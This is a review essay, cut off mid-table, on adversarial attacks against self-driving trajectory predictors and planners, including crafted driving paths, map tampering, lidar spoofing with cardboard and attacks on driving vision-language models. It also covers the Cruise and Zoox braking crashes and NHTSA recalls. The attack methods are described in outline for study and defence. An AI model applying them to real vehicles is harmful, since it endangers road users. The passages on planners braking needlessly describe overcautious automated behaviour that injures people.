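
The team ran this white-box attack against Trajectron++ and AgentFormer on 150 nuScenes scenes. In AgentFormer, one vehicle's past movement can directly influence the forecast for another. The team also re-ran the 2022 search, first with limits taken from the dataset and then with those of a real car. The table gives the ADE in metres.

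| Predictor | No attack | 2022 search | 2022 search, real-car limits | AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 3.58 |

Between 9% and 14% of the paths from the 2022 search turned more tightly than a car can. With real-car limits, that search added at most 7 centimetres of error. *AdvDO* found drivable paths that the older search had missed, and they raised the ADE by 70% to 85%, so large errors do not depend on impossible driving. One likely reason the older search missed them is that it shrinks all the shifts together whenever one of them breaks a limit.

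Most of the increase in prediction error came from the last moments of the attacker's path. When the attacker's car had to finish with its original position, speed and heading, the error of AgentFormer using a map rose only to 2.23 metres.

*AdvDO* summarises its results as a rise in prediction error of more than 50% on general measures and 37% on planning-aware ones. The planning-aware measures give little weight to errors about a distant car that is driving away. Planning-aware ADE rose by 40% to 53%, less than ordinary ADE, so some of the added error probably would not have changed the self-driving car's plan.

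### Simulated crashes

Cao's team then connected the predictor to two planners. One follows simple rules and keeps to the middle of the lane. The other samples many possible paths and optimises the car's motion along them.

When the car followed a single six-second plan, the rule-based planner had collisions in 26 of the 150 scenes and the optimising planner in 10. When the car replanned every half second and the attack corrupted six successive forecasts, the rule-based planner had collisions in 12 scenes and the optimising planner in 7. The optimising planner also left the road in 43 scenes without replanning and 23 with it. The rule-based planner never left the road, but it couldn't dodge oncoming cars because it kept to the lane centre.

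In one *AdvDO* scene, the false forecast makes the self-driving car stop, and another vehicle hits it from behind. Zhang and colleagues had only inferred that this could happen. But the simulation replayed the other vehicles' recorded movements, so the car behind could not brake in response. *AdvDO* also gives no collision count for the same scenes without an attack. The results show that a corrupted forecast can change where the car goes, but they do not reliably indicate how often it would crash.

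The team also tried adversarial training, which cut AgentFormer's error under attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, removing 54% of the error that the attack had added. In normal traffic, though, the share of forecasts that missed the real path by too much rose from 28.2% to 35.1%, and the share that left the road rose from 4.7% to 8.1%. Training on paths from the 2022 search gave worse results both under attack and in normal traffic.

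### Gentler driving and less knowledge of the model

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, pointed out that a path made with AdvDO's method, though drivable, gradually drifts from the original and leaves an unnatural join where the car returns to its real course. They first search for a path that misleads the predictor, whether or not a car could follow it. A simulated car then steers towards that path, always aiming at a point some distance ahead, and finally merges into the path the real car took next.

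The resulting accelerations never exceeded 1.8 m/s², which is within the range of ordinary driving. The team estimated that about 10% of the paths from the 2022 search needed more than 6 m/s², the usual limit for an ordinary car. The gentler paths still raised the ADE by 120% and the FDE by 82% on average, across two predictors and two datasets. Yin and colleagues didn't connect the predictors to a planner, so they didn't directly test the effect on braking.

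Both of these attacks require the predictor's internal parameters, whereas *DTP-Attack* needs only a yes-or-no answer about each forecast. For a fake turn, the answer is "yes" if the forecast deviates by more than 2 metres to the chosen side. The method starts with a large random change to the path that gives a "yes", then moves the path back towards the original in small steps, keeping only those that still give a "yes". In one scene, the first successful path differed from the original by 9.48 on the team's measure, which they give in metres. The difference fell to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after about 2,000.

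The attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against predictors without a map and in 41% against Trajectron++ with a map. An attack counted as successful only if it caused the required deviation and passed a check on vehicle dynamics. When the aim was only to make the forecast worse, the average displacement error (ADE) rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2.

The gap between 41% and the other figures is stronger evidence that maps help than the 2022 experiment provided. This may be because a map makes the model less likely to predict a turn where there is nowhere to turn. The map helped less against the gentler paths of Yin and colleagues, which added about 3.4 metres to Trajectron++'s error with or without it.

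A passing driver would not learn even the yes-or-no answer that *DTP-Attack* needs. The experiments got this answer by comparing the forecast with the path the car later took, and a self-driving car doesn't display its forecasts. An attacker could watch for braking instead, but would be unlikely to get 1,000 attempts at the same scene. The method suits someone who has a copy of the driving software and can practise on it. The team argues that a falsely predicted left turn would trigger emergency braking, but did not test this with a planner.

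### Hiding a real collision

Most of these attacks alter only the past movement that the predictor takes as input. Schumann and colleagues argue that the attacker's future path matters too. For example, a driver might want to turn left while appearing to go straight on. If the crafted approach leaves the car too fast or too badly placed to make the turn, it will have to go straight on, as predicted.

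They therefore altered the past and future paths together, and used this to study an attack that hides a collision. Their driving-simulator data contained 1,024 left turns across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. The largest shift in the turning car's past positions averaged about 7 centimetres. In 72% of cases the turning car's new path led into the self-driving car, while fewer than 2% of the predictor's candidate paths showed a collision. The forecasts covered 1.2 seconds and were made when the self-driving car could only just have stopped.

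Schumann and colleagues describe this as far more dangerous than a needless stop, but it is less clear that it reveals a flaw in the predictor. The attack barely changed the past movement, which still looked like an ordinary turn, so Trajectron++ forecast one. The danger came from what the driver did afterwards. Changing the acceleration by 2 m/s², the attack's limit, shifts a car's position by about 1.4 metres in 1.2 seconds, which can be enough to turn a near miss into a crash. No predictor can detect an intention that has not yet affected how the car moves. The self-driving car in these recordings also drove straight on at a constant speed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a planner could have reduced the harm.

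### Attacks through the map and the sensors

In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (2023), Zheng, Ying and colleagues studied attacks that change the map, partly because driving a crafted path close to another car puts the attacker at risk. Zhang and colleagues had recommended map input partly because nobody can alter a map by driving. But self-driving cars download map updates, and Zheng and colleagues assumed the attacker had broken into the server that supplies them.

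The tests used four predictors and the nuScenes dataset. Two predictors took the map as an image and two as a series of points along the lanes. The attacker could make faint changes across the image, flip up to 50 of its 10,000 pixels, or move the lane points by up to 1 metre. The average increase in prediction error ranged from 29% in average displacement error (ADE) for the least affected predictor to 110% in final displacement error (FDE) for the most affected.

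White-box attacks increased prediction error the most. They raised Trajectron++'s average displacement error from 2.37 to 4.43 metres, while a black-box attack raised it only to 2.71. These scores use the best of ten candidate paths, so after the white-box attack even the best candidate was usually far from the car's actual path. In one example the predictor forecast a lane change for a car that stayed in its lane. The team didn't test how a planner would respond. A simple image filter removed nearly all the added error for the two image-based predictors, and smoothing the lane points reduced it less for the other two.

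Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, attacked the predictor through the self-driving car's sensors. They placed ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard, around a parked car to distort the lidar-based estimate of its position and heading. The errors registered as movement, so the predictor forecast that the parked car would pull out, and the planner reacted to that forecast.

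In tests of the attack on 100 nuScenes scenes, the parked car's predicted path crossed the self-driving car's planned path in 63% of forecasts. The team calls this figure a collision rate, although no vehicles collided. The planner's behavior is more informative about driving. In more than half of 400 runs, it switched to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

The team also drove a test car past a parked Tesla at 5 and 10 km/h and fed the recordings to the driving software. In 18 of 20 runs the planned path changed by more than 1 metre, and the examples include decisions to brake suddenly. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 10 km/h stops in about 65 centimetres, so these trials provide little evidence about hard braking at road speeds. The effect also depends on the self-driving car's position, and Lou and colleagues note that a car that brakes at the critical point may return to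 normal moments later. Their system used only lidar, and a car that also used cameras might estimate the parked car's position more accurately.

### Planners that stop for harmless objects

A car can also stop needlessly when its sensing and forecasts are both correct. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for rules in planning software that make a car give up for no good reason. They tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system.

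The tool PlanFuzz has to distinguish overcaution from correct stops, such as stopping for a box in the middle of the lane. Its developers therefore specified conditions under which the car should keep driving, for example when every object is off the road. The tool places objects that meet those conditions and measures how close the planner's code comes to the wrong decision. It then varies the most promising arrangements until the planner makes that decision or time runs out.

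The search found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulated examples, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside an empty road made the car stop permanently. In another simulation, the car abandoned a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes.

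One of the flaws involved a safety margin of 0.4 metres, which Apollo's code added to each stationary object before checking whether the remaining width was at least 2.11 metres, the width of the car. If a lane is 2.9 metres wide and has a box just outside each edge, the margins leave 2.1 metres. The planner treats the lane as blocked because this is one centimetre too narrow, although the car would have almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side.

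A better predictor would not fix this, because nothing in the scene is moving. The flaw is in a fixed rule chosen for safety, and that rule also keeps the car from scraping objects that really are in its way.

### Driving models without a separate predictor

Apart from the work on planners, all these attacks target a predictor built as a separate component. Some newer end-to-end systems are vision-language models, which also describe or reason about the scene in words. Most of the recent tests of end-to-end systems alter the camera input.

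*UniAda* (2026) adds the same faint pattern to every camera image. The pattern changed both steering and acceleration in three end-to-end systems, and caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than the closest earlier method did. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average success rate of 54% across planning, prediction and perception tasks. That rate is based on the models' written answers, so it doesn't measure how a car would have driven.

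Two papers from 2026 test attacks on driving models in closed loop. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* uses the CARLA simulator to test whether printed patches can hide pedestrians at a crossing or disturb steering on a highway. *AD²* tests end-to-end models against blurred images, electromagnetic interference and false objects, and says that earlier research had hardly examined this kind of robustness in closed loop.

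*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, an Nvidia model that generates written reasoning before it outputs a path. Successful attacks caused about three or four additional collisions in closed-loop simulation. The newer version was somewhat more robust. Such small counts are hard to interpret because an attack sometimes replaced one failure with another in a run that was already going badly. *ReasonBreak* concludes that open-loop errors do not capture the effect on safety.

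Image attacks show that end-to-end models are vulnerable, but not that they mispredict how other cars will move, since a model may instead have failed to detect a pedestrian. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) is more relevant to prediction errors because it attacks models through the way other vehicles drive. It tested two well-known end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, which forecast other vehicles' motion within one jointly trained network. Both performed well in steady traffic and clearly worse when the surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially.

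These results could mean that the models forecast the other vehicles badly, or that they forecast them well but responded badly. The probing study by Jeon and colleagues supports the first explanation, since internal forecasts of a critical vehicle often came too late even without an attack. Combining the parts has therefore not removed the weakness. However, the other vehicles created real conflicts, whereas a car on a crafted path in the 2022 experiment could stay in its lane and still cause a false alarm. None of these studies measured how a shift of 20 centimetres in another car's path affects an end-to-end model.

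### How realistic is the threat?

Someone can make a self-driving car brake by cutting in front of it, without a copy of its software, any calculation or special skill. A crafted path requires all three, and Lou and colleagues consider such paths hard to drive precisely. None of these studies describes a crafted-path attack on a commercial fleet. The experiments used recorded traffic, simulators and one slow test car.

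Cruder methods already work against self-driving cars. According to Wan and colleagues, Waymo, Volvo and Uber have all reported that human drivers "bullied" their cars. Waymo's cars, for instance, had trouble pulling away from stop signs because other drivers took advantage of their hesitation.

An attacker who follows a crafted path can appear innocent, because wandering slightly within a lane does not put a driver visibly at fault the way cutting in does. Cao's team showed 50 of their paths to five people with driving licences, who on average judged only 2.2 of them to break traffic rules. For most purposes, though, roadside objects would serve an attacker better, because they need no driving, put the attacker in no danger and can affect every vulnerable car that passes.

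The usual reply to this objection, which Zhang and colleagues gave, is that ordinary drivers may produce such paths by accident. How convincing this is depends on how natural the crafted paths are, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The paths in the later studies are more natural than those of 2022. They follow a model of how a real car moves, and the gentlest need no more acceleration than everyday driving. Cao's team also used their vehicle model to generate training paths that weren't designed to fool the predictor. Training on these paths reduced AgentFormer's ADE in normal traffic from 1.83 to 1.69 metres, which suggests that the vehicle model produces believable driving.

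But a path can be possible, legal and gentle and still almost never occur. The five drivers judged whether the paths broke rules, not whether they had seen anyone drive that way. When the same predictor was trained on paths designed to fool it, its forecasts in normal traffic got worse. This weakly suggests that such paths are rare, because training on common ones would probably improve those forecasts, but adversarial training may reduce ordinary accuracy for other reasons.

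Staying close to the original path also limits what an attack can do. Under that condition, Schumann and colleagues measured an error of 25 centimetres, which is much too small to look like a lane change. However, the forecast covered only 1.2 seconds, which left little time for errors to grow.

The cardboard experiment is a rare direct comparison of random and calculated placement. Lou and colleagues succeeded in 18 of 20 trials when they placed the objects at calculated positions and in none of ten when they placed them at random, so accidental arrangements are evidently much less effective. But ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as one in four, and a far lower rate would still produce errors across a fleet. If one parked car in 100,000 had misleading clutter around it, a fleet that passed a million parked cars would encounter about ten of them.

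The argument that failures can occur without an attacker is strongest for planners that stop too readily, because boxes and bicycles are found beside real roads. Wan and colleagues make this point, citing a video in which traffic cones held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes although they weren't blocking its way. They suspected the planner because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo had published no explanation.

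None of these studies estimated how often ordinary drivers come close to following a crafted path. Researchers could estimate this by searching large sets of recorded traffic for similar movements and checking whether the predictor fails on those as well.

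## Cruise's left-turn crash in San Francisco, June 2022

In June 2022, the same month that Zhang and colleagues presented their attack, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco braked hard because it had predicted a turn that another driver never made. There is no sign that anyone meant to deceive it. Cruise was a robotaxi company whose largest shareholder was General Motors. The fullest official account is Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls.

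### The crash at Geary and Spruce

At about 11 pm on 3 June 2022, the Cruise car was driving east on Geary Boulevard with three passengers in the back and nobody at the wheel. It began an unprotected left turn into Spruce Street, meaning that it had a green light but no green arrow, so oncoming traffic did not have to stop. A Toyota Prius was coming the other way in the rightmost lane, which is for buses and vehicles turning right. According to Cruise, the Prius was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a 25 mph (40 km/h) zone.

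The ADS predicted that the Prius would turn right into Spruce Street, which the Cruise car was also turning into, and cross the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the car stopped partway through its turn. The Prius went straight on and hit it. According to the California DMV's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022), which Cruise filled in, the impact damaged the right rear door, panel and wheel.

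Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* that two people were injured. The police details in Creative Collaboration's *Cruise passenger was taken to hospital following self-driving crash* (2022) suggest that three people were injured. Paramedics took one Cruise passenger to hospital with non-life-threatening injuries, and the Prius's driver and passenger were treated at the scene.

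Much of this account relies on Cruise's own statements. The company declined to release its video of the crash, according to CNN's *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (2022).

### How the forecast led to a stop in a live lane

The right-turn forecast was a sensible starting point, because most cars in a right-turn lane do turn right. It became dangerous because the two paths open to the Prius crossed the Cruise car's path in different places:

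1. A Prius going straight on would cross the Cruise car's path within Geary Boulevard. A Prius turning right would meet it slightly further on, at the mouth of Spruce Street.
2. The ADS expected the right turn, so it placed the danger at the mouth of Spruce Street.
3. The reflexive planner braked to keep the car from reaching that point.
4. Stopping short of Spruce Street left the back of the car in the way of traffic going straight along Geary Boulevard.
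5. The Prius went straight on, into a car that would otherwise have kept moving out of its way.

This sequence follows from the positions Cruise reported, although the filing gives no distances or times. The place where the car stopped was safe only if the forecast was right.

Braking also made it hard for the car to recover from a wrong forecast. The damage was at the rear, so the car would probably have avoided the crash if it had been about 3 metres further along. A car turning at 5 m/s covers that distance in 0.6 seconds. A car accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds, and in that time a Prius doing 40 mph travels 31 metres. By the time the Cruise car could see that the Prius wasn't turning, it may have been too late to move out of its path.

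An emergency layer has to act within a fraction of a second, so it can't wait for better evidence about the other driver. Braking is usually a good default because it slows the car and allows more time to react. But in the middle of a junction, the car may stop in the path of other traffic. It is unclear from the filing whether the reflexive planner checked what would happen if the Prius went straight on. The planner in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) keeps a response ready for either move by the other car in a left-turn conflict.

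### What the Prius's speed should have suggested

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the Cruise car had chosen a feasible path, then slammed on its brakes halfway along it. Cummings cited a report by the car safety expert Michael Woon for this account, and also wrote that the Prius could not physically have turned right at the speed it was travelling.

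A simple calculation supports this. A car going round a curve of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Tyres can supply about 9.8 m/s², so at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) the tightest possible curve has a radius of about 33 metres. City corners are much tighter. NACTO's *Corner Radii*, design guidance from an association of North American city transport officials, recommends turning speeds of 15 mph or less and treats kerb radii above 15 feet (4.6 metres) as exceptions. Drivers can take a wider curve than the kerb does, but a radius of 33 metres is very unlikely.

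However, the Prius could have slowed down first. Braking from 40 to 15 mph at 6 m/s² takes about 1.9 seconds and 23 metres, so a right turn was still possible while the Prius was well back from the corner. It became less likely with every metre the Prius covered without slowing. An outsider can't tell how unreasonable the forecast had become without knowing how far away the Prius was when the Cruise car braked.

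Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 of every 1,000 cars in the lane turn right and 100 go straight. At a certain distance from the corner, 18 of the cars that will turn right are still doing 40 mph, as are 50 of those that will go straight. Only 18 of these 68 fast cars, or 26%, will turn right. A prediction based on the lane alone would therefore give a right turn a 90% probability, but taking the car's speed into account as well would make going straight more likely.

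### What each choice risked

Cruise said the ADS had to decide between two risks and chose the one with less potential for a serious collision. The table compares the ADS's options, including the earlier option of not starting to cross.

| Action | If the Prius turns right | If the Prius goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before crossing | A short delay | A short delay |
| Stop partway through the turn | The Prius probably passes in front | The Prius hits the side of the car, as happened |
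| Keep turning | A front-end collision, in Cruise's judgement | The car probably gets clear |

Waiting was cheap in both cases, but that option disappeared once the car was in the oncoming lanes. After that, the better choice depended on the probability p of a right turn and on how bad each crash would be. If F is the harm from the front-end collision and S the harm from the side impact, braking has the lower expected harm when

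p × F > (1 − p) × S.

If the two crashes are equally bad, the car should brake only when a right turn is more likely than not. In the invented example, the chance of a right turn is 26%, so the front-end collision would have to be nearly three times as harmful as the other crash to justify braking.

Cruise's case that a front-end collision would have been worse is weaker than it first looks, though the claim may be right. To make the turn, the Prius would have had to slow down a lot. Both cars would also have been turning into the same street, so they would have met at an angle rather than head-on. The side impact could happen at close to full speed, because a driver going straight had no need to slow for the corner.

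Stopping in traffic carries its own risks, so a planner shouldn't treat it as harmless. In comments to NHTSA, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) objected to the industry term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state a driverless car enters when it can't continue. The city had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, most of them unexpected stops in unsuitable places. More than a quarter of those with a known location occurred in junctions or crosswalks. These reports were complaints, and few of the incidents resembled the June crash.

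### Fault, defect and recall

The police report named the Prius driver as the "party at most fault" for driving too fast in a right-turn lane. By mid-July, police had made no arrests and issued no citations, and their investigation was still open.

In the recall filing, Cruise also acknowledged that the ADS may not have correctly predicted the Prius's path or reacted enough when that path changed. These are separate failings, since a car that predicts wrongly might still avoid a crash if it responds quickly to new evidence. Cruise added that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, but didn't describe that path or say how it had tested this.

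The police finding and the admission are compatible, because the police were judging the drivers' conduct, while a recall concerns whether a product creates an unreasonable risk. A self-driving car ought to handle some kinds of illegal driving by others. Cruise's defence of the decision is harder to reconcile with the update. Braking may have been the better of the two options the ADS considered, but if a safer path existed, the ADS failed to find it.

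Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, raised another possibility in Automotive News' *Cruise self-driving crash in San Francisco resulted in injuries; NHTSA investigating* (2022). The Prius driver might have intended to turn right and then swerved to avoid the stationary car, though Koopman offered this only as one of many unknowns. In that case, the forecast would have been correct and the braking would have caused the change of path. Cruise's later filing fits this order of events, because it says the Prius "suddenly moved out of the right-turn lane" after the Cruise car had braked. The Prius's speed makes this explanation less likely, unless the car was still far enough from the corner to slow down for it.

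After the crash, Cruise temporarily stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced its operating area. On 6 July it released software with better predictions for situations like this one, then gradually resumed the turns. In late August it filed a recall of the 80 systems that had run the version released on 13 May, all of which already had the new software. Wired's *GM's Cruise Recalls Self-Driving Software Involved in June Crash* (2022) described it as the second US recall of fully self-driving software.

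Cruise called the filing voluntary, but NHTSA told Reuters that the law required it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a fuller text of the same filing, says that NHTSA suggested a recall notice and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position".

Cruise stressed that this was the only such incident in the more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns its cars made before the update. A single event leaves the true rate very uncertain, and the total includes every such turn, whatever the traffic. The filing doesn't include how often its cars encountered a fast car going straight from a turn lane, which would be more relevant.

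### An accidental counterpart to a spoofed manoeuvre

The crash resembles the fake lane change that Zhang and colleagues produced in simulation. In both cases, another car's movement led the predictor to forecast wrongly that it would cross the self-driving car's path, and the planner braked in response. Cruise's account suggests that perception did not fail here either, since the ADS had detected the Prius, its lane and its speed.

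Unlike the car in the fake lane change, the Prius really was on a path that conflicted with the self-driving car's. In that respect the crash is closer to the team's hidden lane change, in which the predictor missed a real manoeuvre. Cruise's ADS wrongly predicted that the Prius would turn rather than go straight, so it braked for the wrong conflict and made the real one worse. The impact came from the side, whereas Cruise's later recall over hard braking concerned the risk of being hit from behind.

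The misleading cue was the Prius driver's choice of lane, which was also much larger than the few-centimetre shifts in the attack experiments and needed no computed path. In the *DTP-Attack* tests, predictors with a map were harder to fool into forecasting a turn. In this crash, knowing what the lane was for probably strengthened the false prediction of a turn, because lane rules describe what drivers are supposed to do and this driver was ignoring them.

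## Needless hard braking in the Cruise, Zoox and Waymo fleets

In December 2022, six months after the left-turn crash in San Francisco, NHTSA began investigating hard braking by Cruise cars. The agency had reports of three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, who then ran into the back of it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the summary that opened the case, lists two injuries. Each car had a safety driver aboard, ready to take over. Cruise said police had not ticketed its vehicles in any of the crashes, according to Claims Journal.

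NHTSA learned of the crashes through its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes if the ADS was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The investigation, PE22014, also covered Cruise cars that stopped in traffic and could not continue. NHTSA later found no crashes or injuries among the stoppages it reviewed.

### Why a car would brake for someone behind it

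A self-driving car may brake for a vehicle behind it if the ADS predicts that the vehicle will move into its path. Suppose a motorcyclist approaches fast from behind and moves sideways to overtake, and the ADS predicts that the rider will pull in just in front of the car. A planner that yields whenever a predicted path crosses the car's own will then brake to let the rider through, much as Apollo's planner did in the simulated fake lane change. This explanation is an inference from brief company statements, but both Cruise and Zoox have attributed some of their braking to wrong expectations about people approaching from behind.

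Braking helps if the rider really is about to pull in ahead. It makes a collision more likely if the rider is still behind the car and in line with it. Take a car travelling at 12 m/s with a motorcycle 16 metres behind it at 20 m/s. The motorcycle gains 8 metres every second, so the rider has two seconds to move across and pass. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rider does not slow down, the gap in metres after t seconds is

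16 − 8t − 3t²,

which reaches zero after 1.33 seconds. The car has by then slowed to 4 m/s, so the motorcycle hits it with a speed difference of 16 m/s (58 km/h). If the car had kept its speed, a rider who failed to move over would have hit it with half that speed difference. A rider who needs 1.5 seconds to steer clear gets past the car that keeps going but hits the one that brakes.

The car would often do better to hold its speed, or to move aside if there is room. The right choice depends on whether the rider will end up in front of the car or against its rear bumper. This is harder to predict than it is for most traffic, because motorcyclists and cyclists can use gaps too narrow for a car and so have more possible paths. Sensors may also measure a road user less precisely at very close range, and the predictor may then treat noise as the start of a manoeuvre.

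### What NHTSA found at Cruise

The investigation lasted 20 months, and NHTSA also collected data from five other operators. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case that August, reports 7,632 hard-braking events commanded by Cruise's automated driving system. The agency concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these caused injuries, and all four involved a vulnerable road user, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other person not enclosed in a vehicle.

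The 7,632 events were selected using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so an emergency stop for a child in the road would count the same as a needless one. The summary gives neither the thresholds nor the distance driven, so readers can't use it to work out how often Cruise's cars braked hard per mile, or how often they did so needlessly.

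Ten crashes is about one for every 760 hard-braking events. A hard stop usually causes no collision, because there may be nobody close behind or the driver behind may react in time, so crash reports would miss nearly all needless braking. If, hypothetically, one in ten of Cruise's hard-braking events had been needless, there would have been about 760 of them, and at most ten could have appeared among these crashes.

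On 9 August 2024, Cruise filed recall 24E-067, which covered the software in its whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles. Cruise said that the ADS might brake unexpectedly in rare circumstances when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. The company listed three possible causes:

- The ADS wrongly predicts the immediate path of a road user close behind.
- The sensors lose precision because that road user is so close.
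- The ADS responds wrongly to a supposed danger ahead that has nothing to do with the road user behind.

Wrong prediction was therefore only part of the explanation. Loss of sensor precision is a perception problem, although it can also make predictions worse, and a false response to something ahead could come from an error in perception, prediction or planning. The software updates changed all three. Cruise did not identify the cause of each crash. In the three crashes that prompted the investigation, the cars were responding to the people behind them, so either a wrong prediction or poor sensing at close range could explain these crashes.

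Cruise counted eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the problem, while NHTSA said Cruise's cars had contributed to ten. Neither the filing nor the closing summary explains the difference.

Cruise did not think a recall was justified. In February 2024 it gave NHTSA data that it said showed unexpected braking was very rare and much less common than among human drivers. It also said that updates had already reduced the problem significantly. In July, NHTSA asked for a recall based on those updates, and Cruise agreed in order to close the case. According to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Unexpected Braking* (2024), Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars and would update the driverless ones before they returned to service.

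Cruise may be right about the frequency, but the filing gives no figures and does not identify the data on human drivers. The comparison is also difficult because a recorder in a human-driven car can show how hard the driver braked, but not whether the driver had a good reason.

The risk also depends on when a car brakes needlessly, not just how often. Needless braking is more dangerous when a motorcyclist approaching from the rear triggers it, because someone is then always behind the car, whereas at a random moment there may be nobody close. Cruise's cars could therefore have braked unexpectedly less often than human drivers and still have done so at unusually dangerous moments.

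### Zoox's two motorcycle crashes

In April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test cars within four days of each other. Both cars were Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's automated driving system, and both riders had minor injuries, according to NHTSA. The cars had safety drivers aboard.

On 24 April in Las Vegas, a Zoox car braked hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Zoox later acknowledged that the car had braked harder than necessary and described the reaction as overcautious. Shepardson and Sophia (2025) reported that the software could behave this way when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Some caution makes sense because a cyclist might still be crossing, but drivers and riders behind expect the car to pull away. The ADS may have forecast that the cyclist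 would enter the car's path, or it may have forecast the cyclist's movement correctly but left too much room in its planning.

The San Francisco crash on 28 April was more clearly a prediction error. A motorcyclist riding between lanes went round other traffic, came up quickly behind the Zoox car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. Zoox said the ADS had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard. The motorcycle then hit the car.

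This forecast could look correct when compared with what happened next, because the ADS predicted a collision and one occurred. To show that it was wrong, an engineer has to work out what would have happened if the car had not braked. Because the car's reaction may have changed the outcome, recorded crashes can't always serve as the correct answers for training or scoring a predictor.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24015 on 10 May. Zoox had introduced temporary measures the day after each crash. It released updated software to the test cars in July and to its driverless robotaxis in November, then filed recall 25E-019 in March 2025. The recall covered 258 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

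NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, attributes a larger number of crashes to the braking. NHTSA examined Zoox's hard-braking data and concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. One was not reportable under the Standing General Order, so NHTSA's crash reports did not include all four.

In its Cruise and Zoox investigations, NHTSA linked the companies' vehicles to 14 crashes. Seven of them caused injuries, and all seven involved a vulnerable road user. A motorcyclist who hits the back of a car has no bumper or airbag to absorb the impact and may be thrown into other traffic.

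Zoox maintained that neither software issue was a defect or an unreasonable safety risk, arguing that the situations were unlikely and the harm was low. It reported that neither issue had recurred after 28 April 2024 or had ever occurred on its driverless robotaxis. The company said it was filing the recall "in light of NHTSA's position" and to promote transparency.

The argument about low severity relies on very few crashes, and two minor injuries don't show that the next rider would also escape serious harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car as it turned into a parking lot. The motorcyclist was thrown in front of another car and died. The article doesn't suggest that the Waymo braked needlessly, but the crash shows how serious this kind of rear-end collision can be.

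It is harder to judge whether the situations were unlikely. Two crashes in four days could be a coincidence, and the two cars braked for different reasons. The absence of further cases after the updates is encouraging, but less so if the cars had few similar encounters afterwards. Zoox's fleet was also small, and a situation that is rare for 258 cars would occur more often in a fleet of thousands.

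### Injuries to test drivers

Hard braking can injure people inside the car even if nothing hits it. In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch published a review of injury records for Waymo and Zoox test drivers from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* lists sprains, back pain and whiplash among them, and notes that some Waymo incidents happened in service depots.

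Transdev, a contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes them largely to aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a car braked for unexplained reasons. At least two other incidents also involved braking for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt stops, some for nonexistent road debris.

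Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Waymo also pointed to its tens of millions of test miles. Neither company's reply included an injury rate, and a count of injuries doesn't show how many of the stops were needless. Test drivers also spend whole shifts in cars that run unfinished software, so their injuries can't show the risk to a passenger on a short robotaxi trip. Zoox's problems may have continued after the 2025 recall, since SlashGear reported that current test drivers said the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

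Better trajectory prediction would have prevented only some of the braking in these fleets. The table groups the incidents by what is known about their cause. One of them comes from Understanding AI's review of Waymo crashes.

| Incident | What the car braked for | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
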